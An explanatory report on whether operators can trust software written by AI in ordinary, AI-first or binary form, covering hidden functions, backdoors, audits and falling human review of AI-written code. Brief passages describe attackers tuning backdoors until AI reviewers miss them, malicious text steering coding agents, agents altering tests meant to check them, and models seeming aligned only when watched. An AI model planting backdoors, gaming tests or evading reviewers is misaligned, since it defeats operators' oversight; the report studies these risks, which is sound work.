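# Software its operators cannot understand: hidden functions, failed audits and dependence on AI reviewers

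## The argument that unreadable code cannot be trusted

Software security has long rested on the assumption that somebody can read a program and work out what it does. AI systems now write a large share of new code, often faster than people can read it, and some engineers propose that these systems stop using programming languages made for people. Critics object on security grounds that an operator (the person or organisation that runs a piece of software and answers for what it does) could not examine such code or rule out hidden functions, and would have to depend on other AI systems to find them. Much of the dispute is older than AI, since few operators have ever read the programs they run.

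### From source code to an audit

People write programs as source code, in a language such as C. A program called a compiler translates source code into a binary, which a processor can execute. A binary is a long sequence of numbers that encode very small instructions, such as copying a value or jumping elsewhere if two values are equal. Suppose a bank's source code contains a line that refuses a withdrawal when the amount exceeds the balance. In the binary, that line becomes a few instructions that load two numbers from memory, subtract one from the other and jump to a different address if the result is negative. The binary usually omits the words "withdrawal" and "balance", along with any comment explaining the rule, because the processor does not need them.

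Early programmers had no such translation. O'Reilly's *The end of programming as we know it* recounts how they entered machine instructions one bit at a time with switches on the front of the computer, until assembly language gave them short words for the instructions and compiled languages such as Fortran took them further from the hardware. A specialist can still work backwards from a binary through reverse engineering. This is slow, and the result may remain incomplete, as the security researcher Josiah Dykstra (2026) notes in *Accountable partial understanding*.

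An audit aims to establish what a program does and does not do. After revelations about the capabilities of intelligence agencies, users of TrueCrypt, a popular disk encryption program, openly asked whether it worked as claimed, and a group called the Open Crypto Audit Project raised money to find out. According to NCC Group's *iSEC completes TrueCrypt audit*, the project wanted to settle the program's licence, produce builds that come out identical every time, and analyse the code in public. The cryptographer Matthew Green reported in *Truecrypt report* (2015) that the auditors found no evidence of a deliberate backdoor and no severe design flaw that would make the program insecure in most cases. They did find a mistake in the Windows version's random number generator, which makes the encryption keys. One of its sources of unpredictable data, a Windows component, could very rarely fail to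 start, and TrueCrypt would then keep making keys without warning the user. Other sources, such as mouse movements, probably made up for the loss.

### Flaws, hidden functions and backdoors

TrueCrypt's mistake was a vulnerability. The *vulnerability* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, covers any weakness that a threat source could exploit or trigger, however the weakness arose. It may result from poor design or unfinished debugging, or somebody may have planted it, as InterPARES Trust's *vulnerability* entry points out.

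Hidden functionality is different, since a hidden function may work perfectly. MITRE's *CWE-912*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, defines it as functionality that is absent from both the documentation and the specification (the statement of what a program must and must not do) and that users and administrators cannot reach through any obvious interface. Its examples include games that programmers hide for fun, fixed accounts that make customer support cheaper, and code that sends credit card numbers to a thief. In one real case, a wireless access point's manual listed a web page as the only way to configure the device, but an undisclosed remote-login service also ran by default. For the security argument, what the operator knows matters more than what the manual contains, so it is more useful to define hidden functionality broadly, as anything a program can do that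 its operator does not know about, whether or not someone intended it.

A backdoor is hidden functionality that someone added on purpose to gain access or control. The US Cyberspace Solarium Commission called it "an intentionally designed vulnerability", a definition that the National Security Archive's *Cyber Glossary* reproduces. NIST's *backdoor* entry, however, includes a definition that requires only an undocumented way in and doesn't mention purpose. Purpose is hard to prove from code. The code behind TrueCrypt's silent failure could look the same if someone had written it deliberately. An auditor can fix such a flaw without knowing the motive, but the motive affects how many more flaws to expect and how well their author hid them.

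### Four obstacles to understanding

An operator may be unable to understand a program because the supplier delivers the binary without the source code. That obstacle is legal and commercial, and a large customer or a regulator can sometimes remove it by demanding the source.

An operator may be unable to read code because of the language it is written in. Most operators cannot read any programming language, so they hire someone who can. AI-first languages, which are designed mainly for AI systems to write and read, could leave them with very few people to hire, or none.

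There may also be too much code to read. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) cites a developer who reported that a week's changes had grown from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000 after the arrival of coding agents, AI systems that write code and run it in a loop until a task is finished. A reviewer working forty hours a week would have to read 250 to 500 lines an hour, and do nothing else, to cover all of it.

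Finally, the behaviour may be encoded in the weights of a neural network, the many numbers that training adjusts. No line of source code states the rule by which the network turns an input into an output, so an operator who has all the weights may still barely understand how the network behaves.

Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016) similarly separates opacity in machine learning by its source: deliberate secrecy, technical illiteracy, or the algorithms and their scale. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) adds a distinction between systems that people could understand in principle but not in practice, and systems that nobody, including the developer, can understand. Withheld source code and the sheer volume of code are clearly practical obstacles. Unreadable languages are harder to classify. A program in such a language still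 consists of definite instructions, and a patient person could arguably trace them one at a time, so even there the obstacle may be the time and effort required.

The security argument concerns code that people cannot check because the source is withheld, the language is unreadable or there is too much of it. Learned weights are relevant only where a model writes or reviews the code. Volume may be the most pressing obstacle. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) argues that the quantity of AI output could overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces anything beyond an expert's understanding. If so, much of the problem already arises with code in an ordinary language.

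### The argument in six steps

The argument runs as follows:

1. The operators cannot read the code.
2. So they cannot audit it themselves.
3. The code may contain functions that they do not know about.
4. They must rely on AI systems to find these functions.
5. Those AI systems may be biased, compromised or mistaken.
6. So the operators cannot know what they run.

Steps 1 and 2 are matters of degree. An operator may understand the part of a program that handles payments and nothing of the part that draws the screen. How much an operator needs to understand also varies. An engineer interviewed for *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (2026) said that a short-lived prototype of a user interface might need no line-by-line understanding, while a database migration requires precise understanding of every statement. Another interviewee would accept less than full understanding if people could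 diagnose and reconstruct the system on demand using logs and visual tools.

Step 5 is a matter of degree as well. The argument is far stronger against a reviewer that misses half of all flaws than against one that misses one in a thousand, though both are sometimes mistaken. Adding another reviewer also gives little protection if it makes the same mistakes as the others.

Step 3 is true of nearly every program, including those people wrote by hand. It supports the argument only when combined with an estimate of how likely hidden functions are and how much harm they could do. The word "must" in step 4 is too strong, because operators have an alternative if some human expert can read the code, or if they can confine the program so tightly that a hidden function could do no damage.

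Step 6, the conclusion, needs the most support. Fallible evidence can still be good evidence. Human auditors miss flaws, but it would be odd to say that TrueCrypt's users learned nothing from its audit. The conclusion therefore follows only if the operators have no independent way to estimate how often their AI reviewers fail, and no other safeguard. It is easier to defend the weaker conclusion that, without other evidence, the operators can have no better grounds for trusting the program than for trusting the reviewers.

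### Critics and enthusiasts

Hanson (2025) makes much of this argument in *Future of Code with Generative AI*. He concedes that human programmers have always left backdoors and latent bugs in their code, but holds that the scale and complexity of AI-generated code make the problem worse, since a model may introduce subtle patterns and dependencies that reviewers cannot easily detect. He compares the opacity of such code to encryption and calls for "decryption" tools that would pick out AI-written segments, infer how a model produced them, identify unintended behaviour and explain what the code does. The comparison is loose, because encrypted text has a key that restores the original message exactly, while a complicated program may have no simpler original to recover.

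Hanson's remedy has three levels. Automated AI analysis first flags suspicious or very complex areas, human developers then review the code with AI assistance, and at the top level experts and AI systems work together on the hard decisions. This keeps people involved, but it also shows how step 4 applies in practice. If the human reviewers look mainly at what the automated analysis has flagged, they may never see a function that it missed.

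"Compromised" in step 5 does not require a malfunction. Suppose coding services come to compete on price, and a hostile state subsidises a cheap one through a shell company. The service could copy its customers' code and insert backdoors into the code it writes for them. A customer could run a model on its own machines instead, but it would still have to get the model from somebody, and nobody can review a model's weights the way they can review source code. This scenario is speculative. The natural defence is to treat each contribution as if it came from a stranger and review it rigorously, which is much harder in a language that no reviewer can read.

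Others welcome the change, or at least want to try it. Stephen Cass, an editor at the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, has asked whether AI systems could go straight from a prompt to an intermediate language, a form between source code and binary that a compiler then adapts to each type of processor. According to Slashdot's *Will AI Force Source Code to Evolve*, Cass accepts that programs would become "inscrutable black boxes", but expects people to divide them into modules and test each one. Instead of maintaining source code, programmers would adjust their prompts and regenerate the software, while still choosing interfaces and algorithms. Elon Musk goes further, predicting that AI will "just create the binary directly", as Machine Design's *Will AI Replace Programmers?* reports. The programmer Mark Seemann finds several flaws in that idea in *Which programming language is best suited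 for LLM-based generation?* (2026), beginning with the loss of portability, which high-level languages provide in addition to readability. Machine code for one kind of processor does not run on another.

Enthusiasts also argue that making AI-written code readable is wasted effort. Programmers write comments and tidy code because human authors forget, change jobs and retire, but an AI author can always come back to analyse or change its code.

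This has some force as an answer to worries about maintenance, but it assumes that the author will be available and willing. *You Can't Open an LLM With a Screwdriver* (2026) describes the model as something that customers rent by the token (the unit of text by which providers charge) and cannot inspect or repair, and that may refuse to act. The author may also remember nothing of its earlier work. In the project that Ferris and Bonilla studied, every session with the coding agent started fresh, and the agent had to re-read a rulebook and task lists to pick up where it had left off. *Epistemological Debt* (2026) uses its title to name the gap between what a system does and what its maintainers can explain. The gap becomes a problem when the system fails and nobody on hand can reason about it.

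The reply is much weaker as an answer to the security argument. An operator who suspects that the author planted a backdoor gains little by asking the author. Even an honest model may explain its own work poorly. Dykstra warns that a fluent explanation can be incomplete or misdescribe the process that produced the code, and that people may then accept it in place of evidence.

### The objection that operators never read code anyway

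A hospital does not read the source code of its scheduling system, and hardly anyone reads the code of the apps on their phone. For decades, almost every operator has been in the position that step 1 describes. They have managed by relying on suppliers, auditors, and researchers who take programs apart and report what they find. Dykstra grants most of this. Defenders have never had complete source code or documentation, and large systems have long been more than any one person can understand.

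People have given up direct inspection before. Fortran, which its designers described in 1957, replaced much handwritten machine code with automatic translation, and checking every instruction the compiler produced became less and less practical. Ferris and Bonilla recount how people came to rely instead on standard test suites, correctness proofs and randomised comparisons between compilers. They caution that the analogy is limited, because a compiler works from a precise text, whereas a coding agent has to infer what a vague request means and may alter the tests meant to check it.

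The objection succeeds against anyone who thinks that operators must read their own software. It does not settle whether relying on AI systems is as safe as relying on people, and Dykstra gives four reasons for doubt. A colleague who approves a change can face questions and sanctions, but nobody is responsible for an agent's approval unless the organisation makes someone responsible. Meetings and audits evolved to match the pace of human work, and agents produce more than they can handle. Outsiders can steer an agent through any document it reads, which is often easier than deceiving an employee. And people tend to say when they are unsure, whereas AI systems sound much the same whether or not they have good grounds. The first problem looks the easiest to fix, since a contract can make a supplier liable for code that nobody has read. Steering by outsiders is more troubling, because the same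 malicious text could mislead both the agent that writes the code and the agent that reviews it.

Ferris and Bonilla describe one case of this reliance. A woman without formal training in software engineering ran a healthcare platform that coding agents had built for her, with separate agents as reviewers. She made the important decisions herself, nothing reached the live system without her approval, and the agents had no access to live data. Her checks covered a respectable 69 of 84 items drawn from public security guidance and US health-privacy rules, but some of them failed without her noticing. Several monitors confirmed that steps in the backup process had taken place, but not that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running and raised no alarm. One report left checks that had returned no result out of its pass rate. Another monitor treated a long job as a failure and kept trying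 to repair it, which disrupted the service. The reviewing agents also came from the same family of models as the agent that wrote the code, so they may have shared its blind spots. A single operator and platform cannot show how common such failures are.

The operator in the case study could presumably have hired a professional to read the code. If no human can read it, that option disappears, and when two AI reviewers disagree about whether a function is harmless, nobody can settle the question by reading the function. Some checks on the reviewers would remain. The operator checked her tests by recreating known failures and seeing whether the tests caught them. This works even if nobody can read the program, but only for kinds of failure that somebody has already thought of.

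Unreadable code could also make backdoors easier to hide. Very few of TrueCrypt's users ever looked at its code, but all of them benefited from the chance that a stranger would. Anyone who plants a backdoor in readable public code doesn't know the skills or suspicions of the people who might read it. If only AI systems can read the code, its reviewers are far easier to predict. *You Can't Open an LLM With a Screwdriver* argues that the capability to evaluate AI-generated software is concentrated in a handful of firms. An attacker who can rent the same models as the defender could test a backdoor against them in private and revise it until none of them flags it.

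## Programming languages and binaries made by AI for machines

People who would give up readable code mostly want to save money or computing time. Most providers charge by the token, which is a short word or a piece of a word. *The Hidden Cost of Readability* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives the price of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, as $2.50 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. A model also writes one token at a time, so longer code takes longer to write.

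Much of a program's text is there for human readers. *Token Sugar* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 25.5% of the tokens in a large collection of Python code were syntax, meaning keywords and symbols. Much of the rest consists of names, which programmers often make long so that others can understand them.

The documentation of ilo, an experimental language that Daniel John Morris released in February 2026 for AI agents to write, compares a short Python function with its ilo equivalent. In Python:

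```
def total(price, quantity, rate):
    sub = price * quantity
    tax = sub * rate
    return sub + tax
```

In ilo the whole function fits on one line, which opens with a header:

```
tot p:n q:n r:n>n
```

The function, `tot`, takes three numbers called p, q and r, and `>n` means that it returns a number. After a semicolon, the same line continues with the calculation:

```
s=*p q;t=*s r;+s t
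```

Operators come before the values they apply to, so `*p q` multiplies p by q. The last expression is the result. The project counts 30 tokens for the Python version and 10 for the ilo version. These counts may be unreliable, because the project also gives the length of the ilo line as 20 characters when it is 36.

A programmer could probably learn this notation in an afternoon, but the loss of the names is more serious. If the third line of the Python version read `tax = price * rate`, a reviewer would notice that customers pay tax on only one item however many they buy. The same mistake in ilo, `t=*p r`, looks as reasonable as the correct version, because nothing indicates that p is a price or t a tax. ilo allows longer names, so part of the saving comes from abbreviations that a Python programmer could also use.

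At $10 per million tokens and the Python example's 7.5 tokens per line, writing 130,000 lines costs about $10, and ilo would save less than $7 of that. The real bill is much larger because agents read and rewrite the same files many times, but paying an engineer to read 130,000 lines would still cost far more. The saving is therefore most attractive to someone who has already decided that nobody will read the code.

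### Shorthand that a program can expand

Developers can get some of the same saving and still keep a readable version. Pan and colleagues removed indentation, line breaks and spaces wherever the grammar allowed it, which reduced one small Java class from 60 tokens to 47. They asked ten models to fill in missing code in four languages. Without the layout, the models had 24.5% fewer tokens to read and, on average, did about as well. For example, DeepSeek-V3 solved 80.0% of the tasks without layout and 79.1% with it.

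The models still laid out their answers neatly, however, so their output shrank by only 2.9%. Telling them to leave out the layout worked well with GPT-4o, which wrote 27.2% fewer tokens in Java, C++ and C#. But Gemini 1.5 removed spaces that the grammar needed, and its success rate in C++ fell from 67.2% to 11.1%. The researchers also built a converter that strips the layout before the code reaches a model and puts a standard layout back afterwards, in 76 milliseconds on average.

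Token Sugar applies the same idea to whole phrases of code:

1. A program searches 15,734 Python solutions to programming puzzles for patterns that recur, ignoring the names of variables. One such pattern is a loop that runs a set number of times and adds an item to a list each time.
2. It keeps a pattern if at least five solutions use it, if a shorthand would save at least one token, and if at least 623 files in the model's training data contain it. This left 799 patterns.
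3. Each pattern gets a new token with its own number. The loop becomes the name of its counting variable, then the new token, then the three remaining parts with semicolons between them.
4. The researchers rewrite the training code in this shorthand, leaving a quarter of it as it was, and train the model further on the result.
5. When the model writes code, a converter looks up each number in a table and puts the full Python back.

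The conversion must lose no information. If T turns a piece of code c into shorthand, then T⁻¹(T(c)) = c must hold for every c that fits the pattern.

The shorthand cut the tokens in the puzzle solutions by 15.1%, or by 22.4% when combined with SimPy, an earlier compact grammar for Python. Three small models used 7.7% to 11.2% fewer tokens when they wrote code in the shorthand themselves, and the share of test problems they solved fell by at most 0.6 percentage points. All the shorthand they produced expanded correctly. The best of the three solved only about a quarter of the problems, so the experiment is weak evidence about the much stronger models that companies use now.

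A notation of this kind does not make a program harder to audit, provided that the expanded Python is the code that runs. The converter is an ordinary program that applies a fixed table, so someone can check it once, and no AI system has to interpret the result. If another tool executed the shorthand directly, any difference between how that tool and the converter translated it would allow a program to do things that the readable version did not show.

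ilo could come close to this arrangement, since its tools can already produce JavaScript, though only in an early version. The translation would look familiar to a programmer, but it could hardly call the variables anything better than p, q and r. A converter can restore only what the compact code still contains.

Some tokens can be saved without a converter. In *ShortCoder*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) cut 18.1% of tokens with ten rules that stay within ordinary Python, such as writing `x += y` for `x = x + y`. They reject SimPy because it severely harms readability.

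### What compilation removes

On an ordinary PC processor, a compiler could reduce the Python example, rewritten in C, to thirteen bytes:

```
F2 0F 59 C1  F2 0F 59 D0  F2 0F 58 C2  C3
```

These bytes multiply the first number by the second, multiply the third by the result, add the two products and return. A disassembler turns such bytes into named instructions, and a decompiler goes further and produces approximate C, as 8kSec explains in a primer on reverse engineering. For this function the result might be:

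```
double f1(double a, double b, double c) {
    return a * b + c * (a * b);
}
```

The instructions preserve all of the arithmetic, so no step can be hidden here. The names are gone, and so are the intermediate results that the programmer called `sub` and `tax`. The instructions show that the numbers can have fractional parts, but not that one is an amount of money and another a percentage.

Larger programs lose more information when they are compiled. The software company Quesma points out that the original structure disappears along with the names, partly because compilers merge small functions into larger ones and rearrange loops. A date, an account number and the length of a message may all end up as integers of the same size, and an analyst has to infer from their use which is which. Even finding the instructions can be difficult. On PC processors an instruction can be any length up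 to 15 bytes, so a disassembler that starts one byte too late will read different instructions, some of them plausible. *Large Byte Model* (2026), by Störtz, Servia-Rodríguez and colleagues, most of whom work at the security company CrowdStrike, describes the tools for this job as expensive and prone to error.

AI systems can help to recover missing names and types. *Decompiling the Synergy* lists this among the tasks that researchers have given to language models, and the makers of decompilers have begun to build such help into their products. A model might well rename the function above `price_with_tax`. That could be right, but code that adds a service charge to a restaurant bill would compile to the same thirteen bytes. The model's name is a guess about the function's purpose, unlike a name restored by a converter, which is certain to be the one in the code. A reviewer who accepts a wrong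 guess may not examine the function any further.

A decompiler can still expose a backdoor in principle, because the instructions that send data to a thief have to be in the binary. But they are hard to recognise, because a reviewer has to search thousands of unnamed functions without a description of what each one is supposed to do.

### Writing binaries directly

Elon Musk predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would create binaries directly and people might stop coding. Allwork.Space's *Elon Musk Says AI Could Make Coding Obsolete* (2026) reports that he was speaking at a staff meeting of xAI, his AI company. Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026) dates the meeting to 11 February 2026. NDTV's *Why Elon Musk Says This Once Top Job May Be Dead* quotes him as saying that AI could make "a much more efficient binary than can be done by any compiler".

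With a few weeks of 2026 left, AI models can write small programs directly in machine code. In November the developer Alexey Fateev had two models, Gemini 4 Neon and Claude Opus 5.5, each write a program that runs a small language model. According to TechRadar's *Developer 'deletes Linux' to make AI run up to 54% faster*, they wrote it in raw hexadecimal, with no compiler or assembler. Gemini's program generated up to 189 tokens a second and Claude's 125, against 104 for llama.cpp, a widely used program for running language models. This supports Musk's claim about efficiency in one case. But llama.cpp has to run many different models, while the AI-written programs each had to support only one, and specialised code tends to be faster whoever writes it. An engine that Fateev had written in assembly language was also faster than llama.cpp.

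George Xenos and Sotiris Giannopoulos tested whether a model could alter existing binaries. According to ilSoftware.it's *Niente sorgenti né disassembler*, they gave OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol the bytes of three programs (a word counter, an encryption utility and a simple ledger) and asked it to add features without increasing file size. The model could not use tools or correct its first attempt, yet all three modified programs passed the researchers' tests. In a public demonstration, llmtobinary's *an AI writes the machine code*, a model writes bytes for a virtual processor designed for the purpose.

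Progress has been fast. As recently as late 2025, *Exploring the Feasibility of End-to-End Large Language Model as a Compiler* (2025) found low success rates when models tried to translate source code into assembly. Musk predicted that people would stop coding, but these experiments used small programs. No executable in the study by Xenos and Giannopoulos exceeded 70 kilobytes. They estimate that analysing a 10-megabyte executable, a modest size for an application, would take about 24 million tokens.

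That works out at 2.4 tokens per byte. At that rate, the thirteen bytes above would take about 31 tokens, slightly more than the Python version and three times as many as the ilo version. Binaries are therefore a poor choice for saving tokens, unless models learn to handle bytes more efficiently. Störtz and colleagues have taken a step in that direction by giving a language model a separate vocabulary for bytes.

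Compilers originally saved labour. engrlog's *Why “Skip the Code, Ship the Binary” Is a Category Error* recalls an early one that did in five minutes what had taken a month by hand. That saving matters less for a model that can write bytes quickly, but writing binaries directly would give up other things that compilers provide, such as portability, which Mark Seemann raised as an objection to Musk's idea.

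Compilers also help with mistakes. A compiler rejects a malformed program and reports where the problem is, whereas a processor tries to execute whatever bytes it receives, and the error may surface much later as a crash or a wrong result. *From LLMs to Agents in Programming* (2026) measured how much a compiler's reports help models write C. Over 699 tasks, access to a compiler raised the share of programs that compiled by between 5.3 and 79.4 percentage points, depending on the model, according to metrics.blogg.gu.se's *What happens if you give a compiler to an LLM…*. In *Generative Compilation*, Mündler-Sasahara (2026) proposes having the compiler check code even earlier, while the model is still writing it.

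Training data could be a further obstacle. A reader of Seemann's ploeh blog objected that a language used only by machines would lack the large body of good code from which models learn. Binaries avoid this problem because existing compilers can produce as many examples as anyone needs, as a user of the coding tool Cursor noted in *I suggest training a code model that directly generates binary*. But such examples would mainly teach a model to imitate compilers. To surpass them, it would need something else to learn from, such as the measured speed of its programs.

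In the same discussion, Seemann's own doubt is about documentation. Every part of a program relies on assumptions, and the code cannot express all of them. An AI system that returns to the program later will need to know these assumptions as much as a person would. Anyone who stored the program only as bytes would still have to keep notes on them somewhere, and Seemann asks why they should not then keep the source code too.

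### AI-first languages that aim to be easier to check

A language designed for AI systems can also be readable for people. Jordan Hubbard, a co-founder of the FreeBSD operating system, designed NanoLang for both. It requires tests, avoids ambiguous syntax and translates into C. In *jordanhubbard/nanolang*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes giving Claude Opus 4.5 a guide to the language and asking for a program that draws a fractal. The result did not compile. He then let a coding agent read the compiler's error messages and the project's example programs, and it produced a working version. One small program is weak evidence about large systems, but it suggests that an agent with documentation and a compiler can write working code in a language with few training examples.

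Zero, an experimental language from the software company Vercel, requires each function to declare its effects, meaning what it does besides computing a result, such as writing a file or contacting a server. The compiler enforces these declarations, which helps guard against hidden functions. For example, if a date-formatting function declares no network access, a reviewer can tell from its first line alone that it cannot send the dates elsewhere, provided that the compiler is sound. Zero's compiler also reports errors as structured data with fixed codes, which agents can process more reliably than prose. ilo has similar checks, including a way to rule out network access before a program runs, so even a very terse language can help reviewers in this way.

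Armin Ronacher, an experienced Python developer, reaches almost the opposite conclusion about code length from the one behind ilo. In *A Language For Agents*, he argues that many languages let programmers leave out types because writing code used to be laborious, and that reviewers then have to work out what each value is. Now that writing code takes so little effort, he would accept longer code if it made a review less ambiguous. Seemann likewise wants an AI-first language to have as many built-in checks as possible, even ones that human programmers would find a nuisance.

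### The case for existing languages

Many of these benefits are already available in languages that people know. Balahan and Seroter (2026), in *Why Go is an Ideal Language for AI-Assisted Software Engineering*, argue that once agents can write hundreds of lines in seconds, reviewing becomes the slow part, so a language should above all be easy to read. Go's standard formatter gives all code the same layout, and the language has few ways to express the same thing, so a reviewer can spot an odd line more quickly. The compiler rejects calls to functions that do not exist and values of the wrong type, which are common mistakes in AI-written code. Go's large standard library also gives a model less reason to import outside packages that may be abandoned or malicious.

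Balahan and Seroter work for Google, which created Go, and they offer arguments rather than measurements. Their claim that a language clear to people is "inherently clear for AI models" is doubtful as a general rule, since the models that Pan and colleagues tested did just as well without the layout people depend on. Their point about review is stronger, because it holds for any organisation that still wants people to check its code, whatever suits the models best.

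Seemann's case for typed languages applies even if no human reads the code. Most buffer overruns, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data, happen because C lets programs access memory at will. A stricter language prevents that whole class of vulnerability, whoever writes the code. Tests may convince people that a black box works, he argues, but it is much harder to be convinced that it is secure. A model that wrote binaries directly would lose the guarantees a stricter language provides.

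So far there is little sign of a move to AI-first languages. ilo and Zero both come with warnings to expect changes that break existing programs, and Zero's developers advise against using it with sensitive data. About 1,500 people had bookmarked Zero's code by mid-May 2026, which indicates curiosity more than use. According to Allwork.Space, Anthropic has disclosed that its Claude models generate more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase, and it named human review as one of the remaining bottlenecks, so people are probably still reading much of that code. Seemann himself expects AI systems to end up writing mostly JavaScript or Python.

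### How readable AI-written code is now

Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design*, compared AI-written code with human code on 2,735 tasks. The human code consisted of 1,000 Python functions from open-source projects and 1,735 solutions from the puzzle site LeetCode, all written before 2022 and so almost certainly by people. GPT-5, Claude 4.6, DeepSeek-v4, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 wrote their own versions from task descriptions. A statistical model scored every version on features such as naming, layout and the amount of information per line.

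On the functions from real projects, the AI versions scored 0.22 on average and the human versions −0.15, and the AI version was more readable in 57% of pairs. On the puzzles, the AI versions averaged 3.25 and the human versions 3.15, and the AI version won 51% of the time. Results varied between models. Gemini 3 won 65% of its comparisons on the project functions, while GPT-5 won 42% on the puzzles. Across all 13,263 pairs, the difference was statistically significant but small, with an effect size of 0.104 out of a maximum of 1.

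The human and AI code differed more in their faults than in their scores. Two of the researchers examined 1,000 pairs by hand, using the most readable AI version of each task. When the human code was worse, it most often lacked comments or had an inconsistent style. When the AI code was worse, the most common problem was needless complexity, followed by comments that restated the code. Some AI versions also called unfamiliar outside libraries without explanation. For a security review, needless complexity is probably worse than a missing comment because it makes flaws harder to find.

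The scores are rough. In cross-validation, the standard version of the scoring model agreed with human experts about three-quarters of the time on whether a piece of code was readable. The study covers only Python functions of 5 to 100 lines, so it cannot show whether a person could follow a whole system built by agents. But the premise that operators cannot read AI-written code was false for single functions that leading models wrote in ordinary Python in 2026.

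## Readable code that nobody reads

A person can usually follow a single AI-written function in ordinary Python, but software companies now produce far more of them than their engineers have time to read. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude's share of the company's merged code (code accepted into the shared codebase) rose from the low single digits before February 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026. The typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

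Anthropic warns that counting lines of code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The count is a better measure of reviewers' workload, since somebody has to read each line. If every engineer writes eight times as much code and colleagues review it no faster than before, an hour of review a day becomes eight.

Anthropic expects people to stop writing code once AI-written code is as good as theirs, and expects human review to become the bottleneck if reviewers cannot keep up. Many of its staff already thought AI-written and human-written code were about equal in quality. A company whose reviewers fall behind can slow its agents to match them or let people read less of the code.

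The leading companies seem to be choosing to read less of their code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, by Ronald Bodkin, Bahrad Sokhansanj and Gillian Hadfield, collects several signs of this. In July 2026 Boris Cherny, who created the coding agent Claude Code, described stages of AI adoption and placed Anthropic at the third, where automatic reviews check the code and people step in only for exceptions. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development work, meaning that it completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. A person can do all of that without understanding the code. Google says that AI generates 75% of its new code and that engineers approve it, which also leaves open whether they understand it.

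Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, as writing "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". His *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, where the remark appears, is mainly about a different danger, that models will learn to seem aligned whenever they think people are watching. He mentions his colleagues' habits because he fears that researchers are "losing the ability and the will" to take real ownership of work that models drive. Bodkin and colleagues also quote roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI researcher, who wrote that staff have to ask one copy of the Astra model to read what another has produced, and that people were still reading the code 1 to 1.5 model generations earlier. They cite this only as posts on X, with no link or exact date. A third quotation, about days when everything breaks "and I don't understand why", comes from an unnamed Anthropic employee describing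 how the job now feels in *When AI builds itself*. These are individual impressions, and neither company has published figures on how well its staff understand their code.

### Human review in public AI projects

Bodkin and colleagues studied 2,135 public code repositories belonging to 224 organisations on GitHub, a site where developers share code. They compared pull requests from the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were widely used, with those from October 2025 to June 2026. A pull request is a proposed change that others can comment on before someone merges it. The researchers counted only activity within eight weeks of each proposal, so that older pull requests didn't have more time to collect reviews.

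They looked for three traces of AI use:

1. Marks in the record of a change, such as a footer reading "Generated with Claude Code" or an agent's address in the list of co-authors.
2. Proposals from accounts that belong to agents, such as Devin.
3. Standard prefixes, such as `codex/`, that some tools put in front of the name of a branch (a working copy of the code).

The third trace, the branch name, is the weakest because people can use such names too. In samples of changes with no other trace, the researchers could confirm AI involvement for 95% of the `codex/` branches but only 42% of the `claude/` ones. AI use was traceable in 16.8% of proposed changes by the second quarter of 2026, or 16.7% without any of the doubtful branches. Both figures are minimums, since some tools leave no marks and a common way of merging erases them. Among 337 regular contributors, those with no detected AI use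 still submitted 2.3 times as much code per quarter as in early 2024, so many of them were probably using AI as well.

The researchers separated 42 "fleet" accounts, which had merged at least 300 changes in a single quarter. They chose these by volume alone, so a fleet account may not involve AI. The table compares the three groups, with the early-2024 figures pooled from monthly data.

| Type of change | Reviewed by a person, early 2024 | Reviewed by a person, June 2026 | Human comments per 1,000 lines, early 2024 | Human comments per 1,000 lines, June 2026 |
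|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI detected | 77% | 79% | 3.96 | 1.82 |
| AI detected | none found | 71% | none found | 1.44 |
| Fleet accounts | 49% | 20% | 1.8 | 0.80 |

Across all three groups, the share of changes merged without any human review rose from 24% to 32%. Much of this increase comes from the fleet accounts, whose share of merged changes grew from 4.7% in early 2024 to 15.2% in the second quarter of 2026. The share of fleet changes that people reviewed fell mostly because new or newly busy projects joined the sample. In the 332 repositories that were active in every quarter, people still reviewed 44% of fleet changes in June 2026.

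The gap between AI-assisted and other changes also depends on the averaging method. The table counts every change equally, so projects with many changes dominate. The researchers also calculated a rate for each project and weighted it by the number of regular contributors. Suppose one project has 50 contributors and reviews 80 of its 100 AI-assisted changes, while another has two contributors and reviews 20 of its 100. Counting changes equally gives a review rate of 50%. Weighting by contributors gives (50 × 80% + 2 × 20%) / 52, or about 78%. In the real data for June 2026, the weighted rates were 78.1% for AI-assisted changes and 78.2% for the rest. So the gap seems to come from projects where a few people merge many AI-assisted changes, while most contributors work in projects that review both kinds about equally often. That is reassuring about reviewers' habits, but users of software from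 the exceptional projects are still exposed to its unreviewed code.

A review can be anything from a careful reading to a click on "approve", so the researchers also counted comments on particular lines. By June 2026 the number of human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of the early-2024 level for AI-assisted changes and to 46% for the others. Most of that fall reflects longer changes, since reviewers were writing only about a quarter fewer comments on each change. The study's totals imply that the average reviewed change outside the fleet accounts had 366 lines and 1.45 comments in early 2024. In June 2026 the averages were 603 lines and 1.10 comments where no AI was detected, and 772 lines and 1.11 comments where it was.

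Comments are only a proxy for understanding. A reviewer may understand a change and have nothing to add, or may discuss it in a meeting. Automatic tools now catch many of the small faults that people used to point out. The line counts also include program-generated files that nobody would normally read, so the rate can fall even if people read everything else as closely as before. Bodkin and colleagues accept that a falling rate does not prove poor understanding and that a steady one does not prove good understanding, but they treat a fall as a reason to look more closely.

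### Learning with an AI assistant

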